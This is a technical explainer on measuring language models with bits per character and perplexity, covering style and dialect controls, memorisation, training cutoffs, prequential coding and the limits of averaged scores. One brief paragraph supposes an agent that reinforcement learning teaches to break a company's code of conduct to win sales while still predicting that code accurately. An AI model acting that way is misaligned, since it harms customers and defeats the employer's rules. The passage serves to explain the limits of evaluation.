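Excess loss cancels out entropy, but it doesn't show why the model predicts a text poorly. A high excess on medical papers could come from their prose, their layout or facts the model hasn't learned. To hold the facts fixed, a tester can write the same content in several styles, much as researchers use translations to compare languages. *Does It Capture STEL?* (2021) uses paraphrases in this way to test whether models can distinguish styles. Without that control, a model could appear to detect formality just by rating texts about jobs as formal and texts about drinks as informal.

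Versions of the same message in different styles usually differ in length, so the tester should compare total bits. Suppose a formal email of 200 characters needs 160 bits, and a casual version of 120 characters needs 120 bits. The casual version has the higher BPC, 1.00 against 0.80, but needs 40 fewer bits in total.

Rewriting the same text in different styles keeps its topic and facts fixed, so differences in a model's fit come from the form. These differences still combine the effects of vocabulary, spelling, format and entropy. Entropy matters because a style that allows more ways of saying something takes more bits even for a perfect model. Scoring every version with a reference model as well corrects for this.

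Vocabulary can also reintroduce the effect of topic. *The Daunting Task of Real-World Textual Style Transfer Auto-Evaluation* (2019) notes that a sentence can have high perplexity in a new style because its content words are rare in that style. For example, a contract rewritten as a sonnet may still contain "indemnity", a rare word in sonnets. The paper proposes masking such words before training the scoring model.

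The choice of rewriter can also affect the score. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) had three AI systems rewrite personal narratives and scored the results with GPT-2. Perplexity fell by 22.6% for GPT-5.4, 9.4% for Claude Sonnet and 4.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If people wrote the casual versions and an AI wrote the formal ones, formal style would look more predictable than it is. The same writer should therefore produce every version, including a new rewrite in the original style.

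### Fine-tuning on the target style

Another control is to train the model briefly on text in the target style and score it again on held-out text. Suppose training one copy on a million characters of legal text lowers its score on that style from 0.50 to 0.48, and training another on a million characters of poetry lowers its score on poetry from 1.60 to 1.52. The tuned copies serve as references with the same size, tokeniser and earlier training as the original. The original's misfit was therefore at least 0.02 bits per character on legal text and 0.08 on poetry.

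The drop measures what the model can learn quickly, such as spelling, layout, common phrases and line length. The remaining score includes both the entropy of the style and whatever the model can't learn from brief training, which may include specialist knowledge. A small drop is therefore weak evidence that the model fits well.

Some of the drop can also come from learning the topic. If the same poets appear in the training and test poems, the model may learn their favourite subjects along with the form, so the two sets should have different authors and, where possible, different subjects. Training should also continue until the score stops falling, because a score that has levelled off is a better estimate of the attainable level. It is also best to start from a base model, because some of a chatbot's improvement may only undo the damage that post-training did to its predictions of ordinary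 text.

### Gaps between dialects

A model that fits a dialect worse could also serve its speakers worse. Most of the research concerns African American English (AAE), which has its own consistent grammar and over 30 million speakers. *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016) assembled 830,000 tweets associated with African American demographics. Demographics indicate dialect only indirectly, since not all African Americans speak AAE and not all its speakers are African American.

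In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Meta's OPT-175B had the best score of any model on a test built from this work, but it needed 40% more bits per byte for African American English tweets (2.114) than for White English tweets (1.506). *Scaling Language Models* (2021) had found a gap in the same direction at every size of DeepMind's Gopher models, including the largest.

The two groups of tweets have different content, so these gaps reflect both misfit and differences in entropy. People who vary their spelling more, or mention more names, write text that is harder for any model to predict. The gap persists in larger models, but that doesn't show how much of it is misfit, because a difference in entropy would persist and a misfit caused by too little AAE in the training data might too.

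Comparing versions of the same text in different styles gives better evidence. *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) masked phrases in such aligned versions and found the largest perplexity gaps for verb phrases, where the grammar of African American English (AAE) is often distinctive. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) scored nine base models on 1,200 reasoning problems written in both standard American English and AAE. Every model had a higher loss on the AAE versions, by 0.56 nats per token on average. At four characters per token, that would be about 0.2 bits per character.

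A difference in subject can't explain that gap, but earlier exposure to the standard versions might explain some of it. Many of them come from public test sets such as GSM8K and HumanEval, which may have been in the models' training data, while the AAE versions are newer. The tokeniser doesn't seem to be the main cause. When Yang made post-trained versions of the models process text one character at a time, their predictions were still less certain for the AAE version in 93% of the pairs.

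*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) paired 17,479 tweets in African American English (AAE) with standard English translations by Gemini 3 Flash. Six post-trained models had lower perplexity on the standard continuations, even when the preceding text was in AAE. On a held-out set, perplexity ranged from 68 to 143 for AAE and from 16 to 56 for the standard versions. Some of this gap probably comes from comparing human writing with AI writing. Gemini also translated the standard versions back into AAE, so the researchers could have compared perplexity on two versions by the same writer, but they instead used the back-translations to check the meaning and to test sentiment labels.

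As a control, the same study lightly fine-tuned the models on matched examples using LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters. This lowered AAE perplexity by 2.0% to 8.8%, closing 1% to 6% of the gap in bits per token. Adding a fixed "dialect direction" to the models' internal activations lowered perplexity more, by 3.5% to 13.3%. At least that much of the score was therefore misfit, and the rest could be entropy, Gemini's influence on the standard versions, or misfit that neither method could fix.

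To measure how well language systems serve people, researchers have to test them on the tasks people use them for, because none of these figures measures that directly. *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017) found that Twitter's language identifier recognised 73.7% of very short white-aligned tweets as English, but only 54.0% of African American-aligned ones. Anyone who used the identifier to collect English-language opinions from such tweets would have undercounted African American opinions by 27% relative to white ones.

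More recent models still treat the dialects differently. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* compared the sentiment labels that six models gave to AAE and standard versions of the same posts. The models labeled the two versions differently for 13% to 48% of posts, even after the researchers excluded cases where translation seemed to be at fault. Llama 3.1 70B had the lowest perplexity on AAE but was the least consistent in its labels.

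Yang found a similar mismatch between perplexity and accuracy. Randomly deleting 15% of the characters from the standard problems roughly doubled their perplexity, while rewriting them in AAE raised it by 65%. But the AAE versions lowered the models' accuracy by 3.09 percentage points, and the deletions and the other kinds of noise and translation Yang tested lowered it by at most 1.23 points.

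## Testing generalisation on text the model has not seen

A language model usually needs fewer bits per character (BPC) for text it trained on than for new text. A large gap suggests that the model has memorised its training data instead of learning patterns that carry over to other text. The gap can also arise because the new text deals with people and events that hardly appear in the training data, or because it is harder for any model to predict.

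Suppose a model trained on news from before 2025. A control model has the same design and trained on the same amount of news, but some of its articles came from 2026. Their scores in BPC are:

| Test text | Old model | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 articles in the old model's training data | 0.60 | |
| Other 2024 articles | 0.66 | |
| 2026 articles that neither model trained on | 0.75 | 0.71 |

The old model's score is 0.15 worse on the 2026 articles than on its own training articles. If the developer chose at random which 2024 articles to train on, the articles used and those left out have the same expected entropy and mix of subjects, so the 0.06 gap between the old model's scores on the two groups comes from memorisation. The control scores 0.04 better than the old model on the 2026 articles. Both were tested on the same text, so its entropy cancels out, and the difference comes from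 the old model being out of date. The remaining 0.05 suggests that the 2026 articles are harder to predict than the 2024 ones, provided that the control fits 2026 news as well as the old model fits 2024 news.

Random assignment is also standard in learning theory. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a random selector splits a pool of examples into a training half and a "ghost" test half. With text, the tester should first remove near copies and then assign whole documents, or the gap between training and test scores will look too small.

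However, a random split can make a model look better at predicting the future than it is. Two newspapers may report the same election, with one report in the training data and the other in the test set. Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) argue in *Mind the Gap* that news and other writing form a time series, so a model trained on the earlier part should be tested on the later part. Although a random split is the right test for memorisation, a split by date is closer to how people use a model after its release.

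### How much a model can memorise

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured memorisation in bits by comparing a model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language. If p is the model's probability for a passage and r is the reference's, then

memorised bits = log₂ (p ÷ r), or zero if p is smaller than r

If the reference model needs 180 bits to encode a passage and the model being tested needs 60, the tested model has memorised 120 bits. This difference is excess loss with the sign reversed. A correct answer to a simple sum doesn't count as memorised, because both models can work it out.

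Morris and colleagues trained small models on random tokens to find the most a model can store. Each token was drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048 with equal probability, so a sequence of 64 tokens carried 704 bits and contained no pattern to learn. Any saving in the bits needed to encode the sequences therefore had to come from memorisation. As the training set grew, the total saving rose, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

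At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store 29 billion bits. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. Spread over that many tokens, 29 billion bits is 0.002 bits per token, or about 0.0005 bits per character. If the estimate holds for large models, memorisation can hardly affect the average score on a random sample of such a training set. This is a long extrapolation, since the models in the random-token test had at most 20 million parameters. The estimate is also a lower bound, because training may not find the most efficient way to store data.

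Memorisation is also very uneven. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that models reproduce more training text when they are larger, when the text appears more often in the data, and when the prompt is longer. A model could therefore memorise a much-copied page word for word but retain almost nothing of a typical page.

Morris and colleagues then trained models on web text, where generalisation is possible. They removed duplicates again after cutting the text into sequences of 64 tokens, because 1% to 2% of the shortened sequences would otherwise have been identical. Held-out loss rose as the training set approached the model's capacity, then fell rapidly once the data exceeded it. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room to store each passage separately has to rely on patterns that passages share.

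They also gave models the first 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether the models could complete it exactly. With a large enough training set, the success rate was almost the same for training passages and test passages. Reproducing a passage is therefore weak evidence of memorisation unless the tester knows how often the model reproduces text it has never seen.

### How scores change after the training cutoff

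Lazaridou and colleagues used a control like the one in the news example. They trained pairs of models with 287 million parameters on equal amounts of text. One model's data stopped in September 2017, and the other's included documents from 2018 and 2019. Both models then scored the same 24,000 held-out documents from those two years.

| Text | Share of control's data from 2018–19 | Perplexity per word, control | Perplexity per word, old model | Extra bits needed by old model |
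|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT news | 6.3% | 21.11 | 22.45 | 2.0% |
| Scientific abstracts (arXiv) | 14.5% | 21.38 | 23.07 | 2.5% |
| CustomNews, a larger news collection | 34.8% | 18.38 | 21.33 | 5.1% |

At about six characters per word, the penalties are between 0.015 and 0.036 bits per character. The penalty was largest where the control had trained on the most recent text, so it depends on the control as well as the old model's age.

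The penalty grew over the two test years, and it grew fastest for names and numbers. It also grew faster for stories about politics and sport than for stories about lifestyle. Words that had recently become common, such as "Novichok", took an average of 9.4 bits under the old model on their first appearance in a document. The second appearance took 6.2 bits if the first was still within the model's context, because the model could copy it, but 11.4 bits if the first was too far back.

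Using a larger model didn't solve the problem. A model with 60% more parameters had 5.5% lower perplexity, but its penalty grew at about the same rate, and by late 2019 the smaller control had lower perplexity than it did. Scoring each new document and then training the old model a little on that document helped more. On scientific abstracts, this reduced the old model's perplexity from 23.07 to 20.98, below the control's 21.38, but the updates made it worse at predicting older text.

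In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested 14 models that companies had already released, so they couldn't train matched controls. They collected text from each of the 83 months from January 2017 to November 2023 and compared the scores for 2023 with those for earlier years. The table converts some of their compression rates to bits per byte and adds the change for gzip, which isn't trained on any text.

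| Source | LLaMA 65B, 2017–22 | LLaMA 65B, 2023 | Change, LLaMA 65B | Change, Llama 2 70B | Change, gzip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.286 | 0.374 | +31% | +18% | −0.3% |
| BBC news | 0.579 | 0.639 | +10% | +11% | +2.2% |
| GitHub code | 0.264 | 0.300 | +14% | +8% | −9.6% |
| arXiv papers | 0.672 | 0.670 | −0.2% | −0.7% | −0.2% |

The gzip figures are a rough check on whether the text became harder to predict. The 2023 code was more repetitive than the older code, yet both models did worse on it. The news text became slightly harder for gzip to compress, so the text may explain some of the models' worse results there. But gzip only finds repeated strings, so it can't show whether the events of 2023 were harder to anticipate.

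Memorisation probably explains much of the rise on Wikipedia. Li and colleagues followed the same 500 articles from month to month, so the training data could contain earlier versions of the test text. LLaMA's 7-billion-parameter version needed only 4% more bits in 2023 than in the earlier period, while the 65-billion-parameter version, which can store far more, needed 31% more. The larger model still scored better in both periods.

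Testing only on old text would also have exaggerated some differences between models. On code from 2017 to 2022, LLaMA 65B needed 5.6% fewer bits than Llama 2 70B. On code from 2023, it needed 0.4% fewer.

Li and colleagues found no decline on the scientific papers, which appears to conflict with Lazaridou and colleagues' results. Li and colleagues suggest that academic writing has a consistent style. The difference in method may also matter, because without a control model, an out-of-date model's decline can go unnoticed if the new papers happen to be easier to predict. Full papers also repeat their new terms many times, which gives a model more chances to copy them than a short abstract does.

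### Models trained only on old text

Some researchers avoid doubts about what text a model has seen by training it only on text from before a chosen date. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They scored it on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a *New York Times* feature. Bits per byte rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

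This suggests that for a few decades after the cutoff, the world became less like the one described in the model's training text. However, the events of some decades may also produce text that is harder to predict. A control model trained on later text could help separate these effects, as in *Mind the Gap*.

Text from after the cutoff can also get into the training data, because old books can carry modern introductions and some documents have the wrong date. Levine and colleagues filtered their data for anachronisms, but their model could still give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such leaks make later events look more predictable than they should be. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of 2,344 events that can be used to test whether a model has information from after its cutoff.

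A training cutoff of 1930 does not produce a model of the year 1930. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* reports that talkie sometimes names Herbert Hoover as the current US president and sometimes James Buchanan, who left office in 1861. Talkie's training text covers many decades, so events from 1935 are only five years after the cutoff but much further from most of the text.

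A series of models with successive cutoffs allows a better test. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several such series, including ChronoGPT, which has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024. A tester can score one article with every version and see where the score drops. The article's entropy is the same for every version, though later versions may also have trained on more text.

Training a model only on old text doesn't necessarily make it the best at predicting other old text. In *TimeCapsule*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model only on texts from 1800 to 1875. Its perplexity on held-out Victorian prose was 45.4% lower than a GPT-2 baseline's, but larger modern models did better still. Their broader training seems to have outweighed the advantage of training on the right period.

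Levine and colleagues also tested how well models trained on pre-1931 text generalise to programming in Python, which is absent from their training data. They showed the models a few example programs and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. The models solved a few problems, and models from larger training runs solved slightly more. Every correct answer was a one-line program or a small change to an example. One model turned a function that encodes a message into one that decodes it by replacing a plus sign with a minus sign. Models of the same design trained on web pages, which include code, did far better.

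### Adding up the bits during training

A final score doesn't show how much text a model needed to reach it. Prequential coding, short for "predictive sequential", measures this by scoring each new batch of text before the model trains on it and adding up the bits. If pₜ is the model after training on t batches, the total for n batches is

L = −log₂ p₀(batch 1) − log₂ p₁(batch 2) − … − log₂ pₙ₋₁(batch n)

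Suppose two models train on the same five batches of a million characters each. The first five rows show each model's BPC on each batch just before it trains on that batch.

| | Fast learner | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|
| Batch 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Batch 2 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Batch 3 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Batch 4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Batch 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| BPC on new text after training | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Prequential code length, in millions of bits | 8.5 | 10.9 |

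The models would score the same on an ordinary test after training, but the fast learner's code is 2.4 million bits shorter. Anyone with only a million characters of training text would do much better with the fast learner.

The model is tested on each batch before training on it, so memorising a batch can't improve the score on it. If a later batch repeats earlier text, memorisation can inflate the score, as it can in any other test that contains copies of training text.

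Prequential coding also addresses a gap in ordinary BPC scores, which don't count the data needed to send the model. The receiver starts with the same untrained network and training program as the sender, decodes the first batch, trains on it, and uses the result to decode the second, so the sender never has to transmit the trained parameters. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) used this method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It encoded the labels in 4,100 bits, about 2% of their uncompressed size, with a network that reached 99.5% accuracy on test images.

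*In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) points out that a full description of the data must include the learning algorithm. This adds little for an untrained network, but a network already trained on the web brings in a great deal of information. Retraining a network from scratch after every example can also take a lot of computation, so testers usually retrain it only after large blocks of data.

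### How much structure the model has learned

After training, the final model can encode all five batches again. If it scores 1.0 bits per character on them, that takes 5.0 million bits. Subtracting this from the prequential total leaves 3.5 million bits for the fast learner and 5.9 million for the slow one. On a graph of loss during training, this difference is the area between the curve and the final loss. Researchers use it to estimate how much information the model learned from the data.

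Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use this idea to measure how much a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. Among all programs that can run within a time limit T, they take the program P that minimises

length of P in bits + expected bits to encode the data using P

The data's epiplexity, or learnable structure, is the length of the best program. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to any program within the time limit. A page of random digits has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, while a page of one repeated letter has little of either.

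In practice, Finzi and colleagues look for the network and training settings that give the shortest total code within a computing budget. The fast learner encodes the same text in fewer bits than the slow learner, so the slow learner's larger area under the curve doesn't mean that the text has more structure.

One illustration of the definition uses rows of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. Each cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbours. Networks had to predict the row after 48 steps. They quickly learned to do this under one rule but made no progress under another. Under a third, the loss fell slowly as the networks found partial patterns, and only this rule produced high epiplexity. All three rules are equally short, so an observer with unlimited computing power could simply run them.

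A model with lower training loss does not always do better on a new task. Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same chess games in two formats, either the moves followed by the final board or the final board followed by the moves. Working out the moves from the board is harder, and this format produced higher loss but also higher epiplexity. After further training, both models did about equally well on chess puzzles, but the model with the higher loss was much better at judging which side had the advantage, probably because it had learned more about board positions.

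Finzi and colleagues acknowledge two flaws in the area estimate of epiplexity. It subtracts one upper bound from another, which doesn't give an upper bound on the difference, and it doesn't guarantee that a program of the estimated length could run within the time limit. Their stricter method, requential coding, encodes a model that learns from text generated by a teacher model. It takes two to ten times as long as the area method. The area estimate is typically several times larger, but the two methods usually rank datasets similarly.

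*Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that neither method gives a signal for each batch that takes little compute and that a training program could directly optimise. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) notes that epiplexity describes the structure available in principle but not the resources needed to learn it.

Finzi and colleagues emphasise a more basic limitation: epiplexity measures the amount of structure, but not its usefulness for a particular task. Their evidence on language models is also thin. They reanalysed an earlier experiment in which a method of choosing training data gave better results on other tasks and a higher estimate of epiplexity. But the method favours text on which loss is falling quickly, which tends to increase the area under the curve, so the experiment can't show that epiplexity caused the improvement.

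A larger area can even accompany worse generalisation. In image classifiers, Yang and colleagues found that a larger area went with a larger gap between training and test performance, with correlations above 0.9. They also proved that, when a network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the expected area is an upper bound on the information needed to describe the trained network. In their setting, that information can include details of particular training examples, whereas Finzi and colleagues look for patterns that are useful elsewhere. Large language models don't fit their training text almost perfectly, so the proof doesn't directly apply to them.

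### From predicting text to other behaviour

A low BPC on new text is good evidence that a model can predict more text of that kind. It is weaker evidence that the model will do well on other tasks, even when they depend on the same knowledge. Lazaridou and colleagues tested models on questions about who held various government posts in 2019. Models with older training data did much worse. But when the questions came with a news article containing the answer, a model whose data ended a year earlier did exactly as well as an up-to-date one.

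Writing is also different from predicting someone else's writing. During scoring, the model predicts each token from the original text, however badly it predicted the earlier tokens. When a model writes, it continues from its own output, so one mistake can lead to others. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent the years 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text did better when the test used the probabilities they gave to possible answers, but commercial models did better when the models had to write their own answers.

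The wording of a prompt can also affect results. *Time Awareness in Large Language Models* (2024) tested models on more than 8,000 events and found that even large models could be unreliable when the same fact was reworded. A model may predict a news report accurately but fail to give the same information when asked an unusual question.

The score is least informative about how a model will behave under different incentives. Suppose a base model scores 0.3 BPC on new copies of company codes of conduct, having learned what such documents usually contain. A developer might then use reinforcement learning to train it as an agent, rewarding completed sales, including those that break the code. The agent could learn to break the code while still predicting its text accurately.

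## What an average over characters hides

Two models can differ on something important and still get almost the same bits per character (BPC). Suppose a 3,000-character article about a poisoning names the drug responsible. One model gives the correct name a probability of 1/2 and another gives it 1/1,024, so the name takes 1 bit under the first model and 10 bits under the second. If the models completed the sentence, the first would give the right name half the time and the second about once in a thousand. Yet averaged over 3,000 characters, the 9-bit difference changes the article's score by only 0.003 BPC.

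A small advantage in predicting punctuation can outweigh that. An article of this length might contain 60 commas and full stops. If the second model saves 0.2 bits on each, it gains 12 bits and finishes 3 bits ahead, so the model that is worse at predicting the drug gets the better score.

Testing on more articles doesn't solve this. If each article contains one such fact, the facts still account for only 0.003 BPC. A larger sample makes a small gap easier to detect, but the overall score doesn't show whether the gap comes from facts or from commas. That is fine for compression, since a bit saved on a comma shortens the file as much as a bit saved on a drug name. It is a problem when someone uses the score to judge a model for work in which some errors matter more than others.

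### A good score from a model that writes noise

A model can have an excellent score and still write almost nothing but noise. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) made this argument about images in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, and it applies equally well to text.

Take a good model p and a noise source q that produces random characters. A third model, m, picks p 1% of the time and q 99% of the time, then writes a whole document from the one it picked. Its probability for a document x is

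m(x) = 0.01 p(x) + 0.99 q(x) ≥ 0.01 p(x), and therefore −log₂ m(x) ≤ −log₂ p(x) + log₂ 100

Since log₂ 100 is 6.64, m needs at most 6.64 more bits than p to encode any document. For a document of 10,000 characters, the difference is less than 0.001 BPC, even though 99 out of 100 documents that m generates are noise.

The penalty is so small because real text quickly rules out the noise source. Suppose p needs 2 bits for each of the first few characters, while q needs 8 because it treats all 256 bytes as equally likely. Each real character then multiplies the odds in favour of p by 64:

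| Real characters read | Odds of p to q | Extra bits needed by m so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.65 to 1 | 5.30 |
| 2 | 41 to 1 | 6.61 |
| 3 | 2,648 to 1 | 6.64 |

From the fourth character on, m predicts almost exactly as p does. It would also continue a prompt almost as well as p, because the prompt is real text. Theis and colleagues make the same point about filling in the missing part of an image. This fault would therefore hardly affect a chatbot, which always starts from a prompt.

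A fault that can occur anywhere in a text is more worrying. If a model has a 1% chance of drawing each token from noise, this adds at most −log₂ 0.99 = 0.0145 bits per token, or about 0.004 BPC at four characters per token. But a 1,000-token answer would contain about ten random tokens, and the model would have to continue from each of them.

Good writing doesn't guarantee a good score either. A program that only reproduces stored training documents writes plausible text but assigns zero probability to new text. If it replaces the noise source in the mixture, 99% of the documents look perfect and the penalty is still at most 6.64 bits, so reading a model's output and scoring it on real text are separate tests.

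### One event with zero probability

The average can also exaggerate a failure. An event with zero probability has infinite surprisal, so a model that predicts a million characters better than any rival still gets an infinite score if it assigns zero probability to one token that occurs. That score is useless as a summary of the model's ability, though it is correct as a code length, because an arithmetic coder would have no interval for that token and couldn't transmit the text.

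Language models are designed to give every token some probability, but a computer can round a very small probability down to zero. Chatbots also often use filters that discard all but the most likely tokens before drawing one. The discarded tokens get a probability of exactly zero, so testers should switch these filters off during scoring.

A developer can remove the danger by mixing a small uniform probability into the model's predictions. If a model with 50,000 tokens spreads 1% of its probability equally over all of them, no token can add more than log₂ (100 × 50,000) = 22.3 bits to the total. The mixing adds at most 0.0145 bits to any other token.

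### When the worse model has the lower loss

Probabilities don't have to reach zero for a few confident mistakes to dominate the score. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, analyse a model that answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy a and always gives its chosen answer probability c. Its average surprisal is

−a log₂ c − (1 − a) log₂ (1 − c)

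A cautious model with 70% accuracy and 60% confidence scores 0.91 bits per answer. A model with 75% accuracy and 95% confidence scores worse, at 1.14 bits, even though it is right more often. It would need about 80% accuracy to tie. The worse score reflects a real fault, because the second model is badly overconfident and would mislead anyone relying on its probabilities. But the second model is still the better choice for someone who only wants the likelier answer.

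Veličković and colleagues found the same conflict in a small network they trained to detect whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. They saved a copy of the network every 100 training steps. On new strings of up to 16 bits, the lengths used in training, copies with lower loss tended to be more accurate (the correlation between loss and accuracy was −0.94). On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the highest losses.

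They also prove that if a transformer of a common type can confidently copy some endlessly long string of bits, it copies some other long strings wrongly, and its loss per bit on the two kinds becomes almost equal as the strings get longer. They tested this with a row of zeros and the same row ending in a one. A single wrong bit ruins the copy but adds little to an average over thousands of bits.

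In *When Mean CE Fails*, Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026) compared the mean loss with the median, which isn't affected by how bad the worst predictions are. They taught a small Qwen model 120 invented facts and tested it on new wordings of the questions. Between the fifth and twelfth passes through the training data, the mean loss on the correct answers rose by 60%, but the failure rate rose only from 12.4% to 15.2%. A few correct answers had become much less probable, while the typical one was almost certain. Over the whole run, the failure rate correlated more strongly with the median loss (0.84) than with the mean (0.27).

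Their other experiment used distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities. Some students saw only the teacher's likeliest tokens at each step. Claude Sonnet 4 then rated the children's stories that the students wrote, on a scale of 1 to 5:

| Teacher's tokens used | Mean loss, in nats | Median loss, in nats | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.489 | 0.632 | 1.92 |
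| Top 40 | 1.520 | 0.620 | 1.97 |
| Top 15 | 1.568 | 0.596 | 2.00 |
| Top 5 | 1.708 | 0.525 | 2.06 |

The top-5 student had the worst mean loss but wrote the best-rated stories, though all the ratings are low and close together. It had learned to favour safe choices, which helps when writing a simple story but increases its loss when predicting an unusual word that someone else wrote.

The median isn't a safe replacement for the mean, because a model could give zero probability to almost half the tokens without changing the median. The mean also isn't usually misleading. Guo and colleagues also rated 18 saved copies of ordinarily trained models that differed in size, learning rate and length of training, and the correlation between mean loss and the ratings was −0.98. For the teacher and its students, it was only −0.22, compared with −0.94 for the median. A disagreement between mean and median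 is therefore a useful warning that the training method has changed which tokens a model predicts well.

### Scoring only the tokens that need distant text

Long documents are the best-studied case in which a small group of tokens is more informative than the average. Most words are predictable from the last few sentences, and *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* suggested that perplexity may measure only how well a model uses this nearby text. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, tested the idea with LongEval, in which a model must find one number in a long list. As the list grew from 2,000 to 28,000 tokens, the accuracy of the model CLEX-7B fell from 82% to 24%. Its perplexity on the number itself rose from 1.31 to 2.59, but its perplexity on the rest of the answer, which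 only repeated the wording of the question, barely changed, from 2.22 to 2.24.

Ordinary documents don't come with marked answers, so Fang and colleagues devised a measure called LongPPL that finds the important tokens automatically:

1. A reference model scores each token twice, once with the whole document before it and once with only about the last 4,000 tokens.
2. A token counts as a key token if the full document raises its log-probability by more than 2 nats, which makes it at least 7.4 times as probable.
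3. Its probability with the full document must also exceed 13.5%, which excludes tokens that remain hard to predict.
4. LongPPL is the tested model's perplexity on the key tokens alone.

One study calculated perplexity for nine models on 50 US government reports and compared the results with the models' scores on three benchmarks of long-document tasks. A good measure should have a correlation near −1 with those scores, since lower perplexity should mean better performance.

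| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Perplexity on repeated phrases only | −0.41 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| All tokens, weighted by benefit from distant text | −0.43 | −0.21 | −0.17 |
| LongPPL | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |

With only nine models, the 95% interval for the correlation of −0.84 runs from about −0.97 to −0.40 by the usual approximation. The first row compares perplexity per token across models with several different tokenisers, so its poor result may be partly due to the tokenisers rather than to averaging. Bits per character might have done better.

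Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) removed that complication in *Cracks in the Foundation*. They trained 26 models of about seven billion parameters with the same tokeniser and data, varying only a few design details, and then trained them all further on long documents. Scores on HELMET, another long-document benchmark, ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. The loss at the end of ordinary training explained 29% of the variation in these scores, and the loss at the end of the long-document stage explained 6%. In their published figures, LongPPL has a correlation of −0.81 with HELMET, so it explains about 65%. The comparison isn't exact, because the training losses and LongPPL were measured on different texts.

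LongPPL still ranked some of these models in the wrong order. One scored 53.7 on HELMET with a LongPPL of 4.28, while another scored only 42.9 with a better LongPPL of 3.83. The first used sliding windows, which restrict most of a network's layers to the last 4,096 tokens. Every model with sliding windows had a worse LongPPL than every model without them, even though some of them scored higher on HELMET.

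For models of one design, LongPPL seems to change smoothly with training. Qiao, Xu and colleagues measured it for 109 combinations of model size and amounts of training on short and long text in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026). A formula fitted to the smaller models predicted the logarithm of LongPPL for larger ones with an average error below 2%. As one model continued to train on long text, its RULER scores improved too.

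Key tokens are a poor guide to other abilities. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared measures for judging different styles of short written reasoning. LongPPL had a rank correlation of about 0.6, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity. Even in long documents, key tokens miss some of what distant text contributes. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) found that doubling the context usually improved the predictions of more than 40% of tokens. Most of those tokens would gain too little to pass LongPPL's threshold.

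### Breaking the total down

LongPPL is one example of a more general remedy, which is to divide the total bits among parts of the text. Suppose models J and K score 100 articles of 3,000 characters each. The tester sorts the text into three categories and counts the space before a word as part of the word:

| Part of the text | Characters | Bits, J | Bits, K | K's score minus J's, in BPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
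| Names and numbers | 24,000 | 60,000 | 54,000 | −0.020 |
| Other words | 264,000 | 168,000 | 171,000 | +0.010 |
| Punctuation and layout | 12,000 | 12,000 | 16,500 | +0.015 |
| Total | 300,000 | 240,000 | 241,500 | +0.005 |

The last column divides each difference by all 300,000 characters, so its entries add up to the overall gap. J is better overall, at 0.800 bits per character against 0.805 for K, but K needs 10% fewer bits for names and numbers. K may therefore be the better choice for answering factual questions, and it may do worse on punctuation only because the formatting is unfamiliar.

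Grouping the same bits by position would expose the model that mixes in 99% noise, because it loses 5.3 bits on the first character of every document. Grouping them by document shows whether a model's lead comes from a few texts it may have memorised.

When a tester knows which words matter, it is simplest to score only those words, given the text before them. The two models differed by 9 bits on the drug's name, which is 0.003 BPC averaged over the whole article but 0.9 BPC over the name's ten letters. Scoring only the correct answers to benchmark questions applies the same idea. A low probability for one wording doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact, since it may give more probability to a brand name or a synonym. It helps to score a false answer in the same place and check that the true one is more probable.

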